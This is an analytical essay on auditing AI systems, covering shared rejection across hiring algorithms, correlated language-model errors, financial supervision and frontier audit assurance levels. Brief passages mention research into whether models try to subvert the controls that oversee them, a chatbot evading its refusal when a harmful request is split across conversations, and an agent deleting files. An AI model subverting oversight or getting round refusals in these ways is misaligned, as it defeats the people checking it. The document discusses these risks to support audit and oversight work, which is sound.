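Each audit under the Digital Services Act covers one service, and an audit of that kind can't find a risk that exists only when several organisations make the same mistake. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those two people get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, every candidate still gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so separate audits would give the same results.

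### Ten employers and one score

Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of rejection at each of the ten employers that use the CV product. If the employers' decisions are independent, the probability that all ten reject the applicant is

0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.028.

If all ten employers use the same score and cut-off, the first decision settles the other nine, and the probability of being rejected by all ten is 0.70. Out of 10,000 such applicants, 7,000 would be rejected everywhere, compared with about 280 if the employers decided independently. Either way, each employer would see a rejection rate of 70% in its own records.

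An auditor needs to follow each applicant across employers to tell the two cases apart. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. For the ten employers with a shared cut-off, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.028, or about 25.

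A high ratio does not prove that shared software is to blame. Suppose the employers use unrelated tools, but half the applicants are well qualified and have a 50% chance of rejection at each employer, while the other half are poorly qualified and have a 90% chance. The average is still 70%, but the share rejected everywhere is

(0.5<sup>10</sup> + 0.9<sup>10</sup>) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.175.

The ratio is about six, even though no two employers share anything. To attribute this ratio to the software, an auditor would need to account for qualifications.

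### Interviews and jobs

The ten-employer calculation also assumes that each employer keeps its cut-off fixed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without work. If each of the ten employers has one vacancy, ten people get jobs even with a shared ranking, because the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on.

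Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. Ten separate algorithms are less likely to all be biased against a group than a single algorithm is. But with separate algorithms, people can be shut out even without such bias. A candidate whom all ten employers rank second gets no job if each employer ranks a different person first. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

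The 0.70 is the share of applicants whom no recruiter considers, and Hedden and Raghavan's argument implies that a shared product would not necessarily raise unemployment by that amount. The argument is weaker where one person's success does not take a place from another. If three speech-recognition products all fail to understand the same person, for example, nobody else gains. Hedden and Raghavan also acknowledge that when employers all pursue the same candidates, hiring searches can fail and some jobs may stay empty.

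### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a comparable shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those at the other firm, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

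The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either ranking is better on average than the second candidate on that ranking.
- The firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that would lead the two firms to hire worse people overall if both used it than if both used their own evaluators. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

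The loss falls on the firm that hires second. If it uses the shared ranking, it takes the second name on a list that may contain a mistake, whereas its own evaluator would give it a fresh opinion on everyone who is left. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this with a committee filling two posts. After choosing the first person, the committee may do better to rank the remaining candidates again than to take the runner-up from its original list.

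The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. In an example with three candidates, the expected total value of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from sharing it. The conditions also fail for some patterns of error, and sharing then makes no difference or even helps. Kleinberg and Raghavan left a general proof for more than two firms as an open problem.

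*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss from monoculture in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Both papers measure the total value of the people hired. Even if that total falls only slightly, the people whom the shared algorithm misjudges could lose a lot.

### People failed by every system

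Toups and colleagues looked for shared failures in commercial AI products. They used an existing record of how products from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM performed on 11 standard datasets from 2020 to 2022. The tasks were to recognise spoken commands, emotions in faces, and positive or negative opinions in text, with three products for each task. In all 11 datasets, the three products failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The share of items that all three got wrong ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%.

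The table gives four of the datasets. The third column is the product of the three error rates.

| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three products | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB, emotions in faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| IMDB, opinions in text | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
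| WAIMAI, opinions in text | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements to individual products did little for people whom every product failed. When one product improved, only about 10% of the items it corrected were ones that both competitors also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have corrected. In one year, Amazon's text product corrected 78 shared failures on the WAIMAI dataset and created 78 new ones. An auditor examining only Amazon would have reported an improvement and could not have seen which failures its competitors shared.

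People share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the doctors' results overlapped even more than the models'. The models' results overlapped most on the darkest skin, where the rate at which both failed was 8.2 percentage points above the level expected from independent errors, compared with 1.5 points below it on the lightest skin. The doctors' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

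Part of the overlap arises because some items are hard for everyone. Where both dermatologists were right, the models' errors matched the prediction for independent errors almost exactly. But difficulty would have to vary a great deal to explain all the overlap in the commercial products. When Toups and colleagues fitted a simple model to the data, about a quarter of items had to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average.

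Shared training data is another possible cause. In a 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on credit and census records. The models in each set were given either the same records or different records from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two cases, but joint failures were generally more common among models trained on the same records. The overlap in failures was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an auditor who compares only group averages, as in New York's impact ratio, could miss it.

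Experiments with shared general-purpose models gave mixed results. On a task with photographs of faces, the outcomes of models built on a common base overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. An auditor therefore has to compare the decisions of ten hiring products to find out whether they reject the same people, even if all ten run on the same underlying model.

### One vendor's records from 156 employers

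The largest study of real applicants, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics screened these people by how they played short online games. Its models compared their play with that of people already in the job and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read, so the researchers treated the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

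Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had had that rejection rate and the decisions had been independent, the two figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because people who apply often may choose more selective positions. The researchers used the actual rate at each position and still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than independence predicts.

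The vendor's methods partly explain this. It kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year. Also, 42 of the models served more than one company, and anyone who applied for two positions that used the same model got the same score for both.

For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening.

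This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the invented applications to be about equally attractive, while real applicants differ in ability. Real data could therefore show an excess even if every employer relied on its own recruiters, as in the example of well and poorly qualified applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

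A simulation offers better evidence on whether the people rejected everywhere were unsuitable. Because the models always give the same answer to the same input, pymetrics could run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers then limited each person to models that had assessed people with similar application histories. Applicants then needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

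Pooled figures hid unequal treatment here, as they can in New York's shared audits. Across all positions, the selection rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants. But when the researchers examined positions one at a time, they found that in 10.6% of those with enough data, the selection rate for Black applicants fell below the four-fifths threshold and the gap was significant. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants were for these positions.

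The study covers one vendor that used games to assess applicants, so the figures may not hold for products that read CVs. The researchers also did not know whom the employers hired. They could do the study only because pymetrics volunteered its data and agreed not to control the findings. They worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

### Shared errors in language models

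Employers that buy AI systems from different vendors may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
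| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike. The comparison with random guesses probably overstates how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each of 20 employers picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent rankings would have left out 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, and a single shared model would have left out 75%. Some of the 20% may have been poor matches for the job.

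The results changed when the researchers fixed the number of jobs, as Hedden and Raghavan recommend. With 60 applicants and 30 vacancies, the people hired got jobs they liked more when employers shared a single model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But the shared model was worse than other ways of using language models at picking the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. Employers did best with the latest models from five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

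More recent results suggest that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

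Errors that models share matter even in an audit of one company. If the CV vendor uses three language models to check one another and treats their agreement as confirmation, the auditor should test how often all three are wrong together.

### How financial supervisors approach shared weaknesses

Financial supervisors have long had to consider whether banks that look sound individually could fail together. One method is to measure concentration. A common index adds up the squares of suppliers' market shares, so that 1 means a single supplier. Suppose ten banks buy AI products from five vendors, and each vendor supplies two banks. The index is 5 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.20, which looks fairly diverse. But if all five vendors run on the same underlying model, the index for models is 1. To find this out, a supervisor has to map the whole network of suppliers, including those the banks do not deal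 with directly.

In a stress test, a supervisor gives firms the same bad scenario and asks what would happen to each. For AI, the scenario might be that the main model supplier stops working for a week. Ten banks might each have a sensible plan to switch to a backup. If they all plan to use the same backup, it may not have enough capacity, and the supervisor would notice this only by reading the plans together.

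The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes supervisors' progress in monitoring AI. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on the use of AI. Many asked firms whether they used outside suppliers' models, but few asked how critical those models were. Few collected data on whether AI leads firms to make the same market decisions at the same time.

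The authorities listed several obstacles:

- They do not agree on a definition of AI, so they have trouble comparing figures between countries.
- They find it hard to judge which AI services a firm could not do without.
- They have limited data on suppliers, and AI systems are often opaque and change quickly.
- Most of their data collection is voluntary for firms, and much of it happens irregularly.

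The board therefore proposed indicators of how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could switch. In June 2026 it also consulted on 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). These include adding AI-related cyber scenarios to firms' tests and exercises, and managing the risks of relying on a few suppliers.

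PYMNTS reports a survey from October 2025 to January 2026 in which 76% of financial institutions said they relied on OpenAI. Across all respondents, just over half used Google's models and slightly more than a third used Anthropic's. These figures do not show how much damage an outage would do, because a bank that uses a model to draft emails counts the same as one that uses it to approve loans.

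Supplier concentration is a better guide to the risk of a joint outage than to the risk of joint mistakes. Ten banks with ten suppliers could still turn down the same borrowers, because models from different companies make many of the same errors. A supervisor could measure this by sending each bank the same 1,000 invented loan applications and counting the applicants that all ten reject. This would take more work than a survey but would not require an agreed definition of AI.

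### The risks that frontier audits leave out

Whether audits of AI developers should cover such risks is a matter of dispute. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposed frontier audits to harms that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do. They name four categories:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or fraud
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files
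- failures of information security, such as theft of a model
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the encouragement of self-harm

They leave out structural risks, which arise as AI changes the systems and incentives around it. Their examples are the gradual loss of skills as people hand analytical work over to AI, general economic transformation, and greater vulnerability to power cuts in an economy that depends on AI. The audit would therefore cover one person's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot but not a whole profession's dependence on AI.

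Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harm involving AI. The categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as entries about Waymo's self-driving cars, and those in which the harm was not very significant, such as one about a machine learning book that contained invented citations.

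The check is reasonable evidence that the categories cover the kinds of event that people report. It is almost no evidence about structural risk, because an incident log lists events, and an entry normally needs a date, a victim and a visible link to an AI system. If doctors slowly get worse at reading scans without AI, there may be no event to log. Likewise, none of the ten rejections that shut an applicant out of the city's job market would look like an incident. A log might record a disaster that results from a structural weakness, such as an outage that stops many hospitals at once, but that entry would come too late to serve as a warning.

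Researchers would need other data to detect these changes earlier. They could test doctors' unaided skills every year, or compare how long people stay unemployed in cities where employers adopted shared hiring software at different times. Even then, they might struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in medicine or the economy.

### Who should measure structural risk

There are good reasons to leave structural risks to regulators. A developer can't see what its competitors' customers do, and it can't fix a shared weakness alone. An auditor would also lack a suitable criterion, since no standard limits how much skill a profession may lose. Setting such limits involves trade-offs between groups of people, and elected governments have a better claim to settle those than auditors paid by companies. Adding vague duties to an audit could take time away from questions that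 auditors can answer, such as whether thieves could steal a model.

Regulators can't measure these risks without data, and much of it belongs to companies. Toups and colleagues note that no single decision-maker is responsible for people whom every system fails, so none has much reason to look for them. Government statistics often can't replace company data. For example, the workforce reports that US employers file each year contain only totals, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from employer to employer. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, and that lawmakers consider giving researchers a legal right of access, as the EU has done for large online platforms.

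These two positions are compatible. Brundage and colleagues say they do not oppose audits of structural risks, or rules that make companies disclose information about those risks. A law could require companies to supply the data, leave regulators to analyse it, and have auditors check that it is accurate and complete. Auditors are well suited to this check because they can compare what a company reported with its own systems.

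The vendor of the CV product could give the regulator one record per application, listing the applicant's coded identity, the employer, the date, the product version, the score and the cut-off. The regulator could then count how many people all ten employers rejected and compare that number with the number expected if the employers had decided independently. An auditor could sample applications from the vendor's servers and check that each one appears in the file. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a file that links one person's applications across a city could reveal a secret job search to a current employer. The regulator would have to restrict access to the file and publish only totals.

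## Combining the evidence into one audit opinion

An auditor of the CV vendor might have a year of approval records, results from 500 pairs of test CVs, and a count of the people all ten employers rejected. Even if all this evidence were accurate, the audit opinion could be wrong if the auditor used a finding about one thing as proof of another.

An auditor can guard against this by starting from the developer's claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The auditor can write down each claim, decide whether it concerns the organisation, the people affected or the whole market, and ask what evidence would refute it. "Managers approve every release" and "career breaks do not affect results" need separate evidence, even if both appear in the same document.

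### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which an auditor judges the whole company by one part.

In "portfolio blindness", the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved product and treats it as typical. The CV vendor might offer its standard product for audit while one large employer uses a customised version that gives extra weight to unbroken employment. AI developers also have many variants, including unfinished models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An auditor can list the versions using server records or customer invoices, then test the riskiest ones.

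"Configuration drift" happens when settings change and the audit no longer describes the product in use. Suppose the vendor adds an instruction to prefer "steady experience". The underlying model is the same, but applicants with career breaks now score lower. At an AI developer, staff might relax a filter or let a model search the web. The auditor needs to record the settings they tested and have a way to find out about later changes.

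Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. Suppose one part of the CV product reads employment dates and leaves the field blank when its confidence is low. This happens mostly with CVs that have gaps. The part passes its test because it never enters a wrong date. The part that calculates the score treats a blank as no experience, and it passes its own test because the test CVs have no blanks. Together, the two parts reject people who took time off. A chatbot may likewise refuse a harmful request but still help someone who splits the request into innocent-looking pieces across several conversations. An auditor has to test the whole product from start to finish to find such problems.

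The last error is to check security at the wrong boundary. The vendor might protect its customer website well but keep copies of real CVs in a poorly secured folder that its programmers use for testing. An auditor who attacked only the website would miss the easier way in. Similarly, an AI developer might secure its public service but protect its model weights poorly. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. An auditor should list what a thief would want, then trace every route to it.

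### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how many such errors an audit of a frontier AI company can rule out. The table summarises what Brundage and colleagues propose for each level. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus the model's written reasoning and a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | The system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Possible now |
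| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, decision and incident records, staff in several departments | Re-running some company tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that tested and deployed models match | Staff followed the stated practices in the areas examined, if nobody deliberately hid anything | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | The company's claims are very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Possibly early 2027 |
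| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, computing hardware, inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at these two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to uncover deliberate fraud. An AAL-1 assessment would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments that had not yet begun.

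No published audit appears to have claimed AAL-2 by early December 2026, although the expected date has passed. METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came closest. METR examined the companies rather than a single public model, and it had access to the internal models' unedited reasoning. But the assessment ran only from 16 February to 16 March. The companies supplied much of the information about how they used and monitored AI, whereas an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. METR also let any company leave the pilot without public notice at any time before approving the release of its information. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

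Evaluators who work inside the companies may get further. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the four projects, in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.

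Apollo's team could reach a well-supported answer to that question without learning whether a thief could steal OpenAI's models, so high assurance doesn't imply a wide scope. An auditor who spends four months on one control may be able to give strong assurance about it, while one who reads every policy in the company in two weeks can give only weak assurance.

The AAL scale partly mixes level of assurance with scope, because auditors at higher levels also examine more of the company. At AAL-1 the auditor studies one system, while at AAL-3 all the company's activities are in scope unless the parties agree otherwise. A reader should therefore look for a stated scope as well as the level. Even an AAL-4 audit covers only one company's conduct, and Brundage and colleagues leave structural risks out of their design.

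### What each kind of evidence can support

In the next table, "supports" means that good evidence of this kind can justify a conclusion by itself, given a suitable criterion. "Informs" means that it can help the auditor choose tests or interpret results, but other evidence has to justify the conclusion.

| Evidence | Organisation level | Impact level | Systemic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, interviews and control tests | Supports | Informs | Informs |
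| Expert review of risk management | Supports | Informs | Informs |
| Tests on the AI system | Supports, for technical controls | Supports, for how the system treats the cases tested | Informs |
| Data on outcomes | Informs | Supports, with a fair comparison group | Informs |
| Published audit reports | Informs | Informs | Informs |
| Studies across many organisations | Informs | Informs | Supports |

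Published audit reports are never rated above "informs" because they are someone else's conclusions. An auditor may be able to rely on another auditor's work, but only after checking its scope, methods and date.

Tests on one system are relevant to a conclusion about systemic risk, but they are not enough to support it. If the CV product wrongly rejects an applicant, the auditor has found an error that ten employers might share. That depends on their cut-offs and on what their recruiters do with the scores. Sending the same test applications to all ten employers would turn the test into a study across organisations.

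Evidence from one level can also explain a finding at another. Suppose paired tests show a penalty for career breaks, and the change records show that the supplier updated the underlying model in June. The auditor can run the same pairs on the older model, if the supplier still offers it. If the penalty appears only with the newer model, the vendor needs to fix the product and add a control over supplier changes.

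### A model opinion on the CV vendor

An opinion on the CV vendor might read as follows, assuming the auditor and the vendor agreed on the criteria before the work began.

> *Scope.* We examined the vendor's release controls from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026, and the CV product that ten employers in the city were using on 30 November 2026.
>
> *Organisation level: qualified conclusion, reasonable assurance.* The vendor's policy requires a manager to approve every release. The control was suitably designed and staff followed it, except that it does not cover changes to the underlying model. We chose 59 of 1,200 releases at random from server records and found an approval for each. This rules out a rate of unapproved releases of 5% or more, with 95% confidence. The model's supplier confirmed three changes during the year, and the vendor did not retest its product after any of them.
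>
> *Impact level: adverse conclusion, reasonable assurance.* The vendor promises customers that a career break of up to one year does not affect whether an applicant advances. The product did not meet this promise. We submitted 500 pairs of CVs that differed only in whether they showed a one-year break. In 30 pairs only the CV without a break advanced, and in 10 only the CV with a break did.
>
> *Systemic level: disclaimer.* We reach no conclusion on whether the product adds an unacceptable risk to the city's job market, because we found no suitable criterion for how much shared rejection is acceptable. Of 2,000 people who applied to all ten employers, 900 fell below every cut-off. Each employer's cut-off excluded 70% of these 2,000 people, so independent decisions would have excluded about 56 of them everywhere. We did not measure applicants' qualifications and cannot say how much of the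 difference the product caused.
>
> *Exclusions.* We did not test for discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. We did not examine recruiters' decisions after screening or the security of applicants' data.
>
> *Expiry.* This opinion expires on 31 May 2027. The impact-level conclusion lapses earlier if the supplier changes the underlying model, or if the product gives a different result from the one on 30 November for more than 10 of the 1,000 reference CVs that we hold.
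>
> *Recommendations.* The vendor should remove the penalty for career breaks and retest the product whenever the supplier changes the model. We will then repeat the paired test with new CVs.
>
> *Independence.* The vendor paid a fixed fee, which made up 4% of our income this year. Nobody on the team holds shares in the vendor or has worked for it.

The opinion has no overall grade because averaging the three conclusions would let the good approval records partly offset the unfair treatment of applicants, even though the records do not help those applicants. The disclaimer is more useful than saying nothing, because a regulator could decide to investigate because of the count of 900 people.

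Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The model opinion follows that structure but uses the older terms "reasonable assurance", "qualified" and "adverse", because the AAL scale is for frontier AI companies.

### When findings expire

The vendor releases more than three versions a day on average, so an opinion that lapsed with every release would not last a day. If it lapsed only once a year, customers could still be relying on it long after the product had changed. The auditor therefore has to decide which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new audit. The threshold of 10 CVs in 1,000 is a judgment, and another auditor might choose 5 or 20.

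The baseline for comparison matters as much as the threshold. Comparing each day's results with those from the audit date catches slow changes as well as sudden ones. If the vendor compared them with the previous day's results instead, 2 CVs in 1,000 could change every day for a month without an alert. The auditor should keep the 1,000 reference CVs secret, since the vendor could otherwise adjust the product to give the right results for them.

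Continuous auditing, in which auditors or their software keep checking between full audits, suits some kinds of evidence better than others. Brundage and colleagues, like Gomez and colleagues, would check different things at different frequencies. They also want a separate review after each new release, major training run or serious incident, and they want software to continuously monitor settings and the behaviour of the public service.

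A certificate could then state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amended certificate. Outsiders can already detect some changes to AI models. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks public services for changes in a model's "fingerprint", so an auditor need not wait for the company to announce an update. If the tool detects a change, someone still has to find out whether it did any harm.

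### Who pays and chooses the auditor

The most common objection to private audits is that the audited company usually pays for them. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. A company that dislikes an opinion can also look for another auditor, as X was free to do after its negative opinion in 2024.

There is experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported on a two-year trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were above it. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their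 readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's risk management.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives for AI, including payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy. They recommend none yet, because evidence on what would work is limited, but they want progress by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that AI companies would no longer choose their own evaluators.

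Even if someone else paid for the audit, the auditor would still depend on the company for access. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR said that its need for good working relationships had affected the project. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These admissions make the report more credible because readers can allow for the pressure. They also suggest that an auditor needs a legal right of access, or at least a contract that the company cannot end because of a bad finding.

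The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses both problems. It asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company, keep full editorial control, be protected against retaliation, and receive funding that continues after an unflattering report. It cites the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of terms that could put these conditions into practice.

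Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. The standard's employment check misses people who recently worked for the company, consulted for it in the past or have a job offer from it. He adds that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage over evaluators. These gaps are serious because an evaluator who hopes to join the company has much the same reason to please it as one who owns its shares.

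Stricter independence rules would shrink an already small profession. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. As a compromise, they would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the audited company but let its recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. Financial auditing also has benchmarks for how much a firm depends on one client, typically 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. Frontier AI auditors may find it hard to stay within these limits because they have so few possible clients.

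The people who promote audits have interests of their own. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for frontier AI audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. This funding is a reason for AVERI to disclose its donors, but it doesn't weaken the argument about the four abstraction errors, which readers can check for themselves.

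### Breadth and depth

An auditor with a fixed budget has to examine each area less thoroughly to cover more areas. Suppose the auditor can check 300 records. If they all concern one control and none shows a deviation, the auditor can rule out a deviation rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If the auditor divides them equally among five controls, the 60 records for each control can rule out only a rate of 5% or more. Covering all three levels makes the problem worse, because each level also needs different skills.

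Even a thorough audit can miss important risks if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York's hiring law, whose scope it says is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

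The model opinion deals with this by giving each level its own conclusion and listing what the auditor left out. The auditor can then examine two questions in depth and acknowledge having no answer to the third. But the opinion would fail the Center's second test if race or disability discrimination turned out to be the product's worst fault. The auditor should therefore give reasons for exclusions, and the people affected should have a say in the scope before work begins. For larger audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole opinion.

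### Paperwork and secrecy

Critics also object that audits reward companies for producing documents, and the EU's first platform audits support this criticism. Auditors can make paperwork count for less by choosing their own tests and keeping the questions private. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors write down their measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can change them afterwards. A second auditor with the same access could then repeat part of the work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a guide for scoring the maturity of a company's process separately from the quality of the outcomes. With separate scores, well-organised files can't make up for a product that treats people badly. Auditors still need records to find out who approved a faulty release.

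Confidentiality is a separate problem, because readers can't check evidence they aren't allowed to see. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a public list of a model's security weaknesses would help thieves, and real CVs contain private information. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

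An auditor's general assurance about redactions may not tell readers enough. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its risk conclusions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any notice. The open letter on embedded evaluators would allow redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. Apollo Research has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. That right lets an evaluator at least tell readers what it could not examine.

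Technology may eventually let auditors test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company their questions. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Cost and small firms

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. A $600,000 audit would cost about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $3 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might decide not to launch a product.

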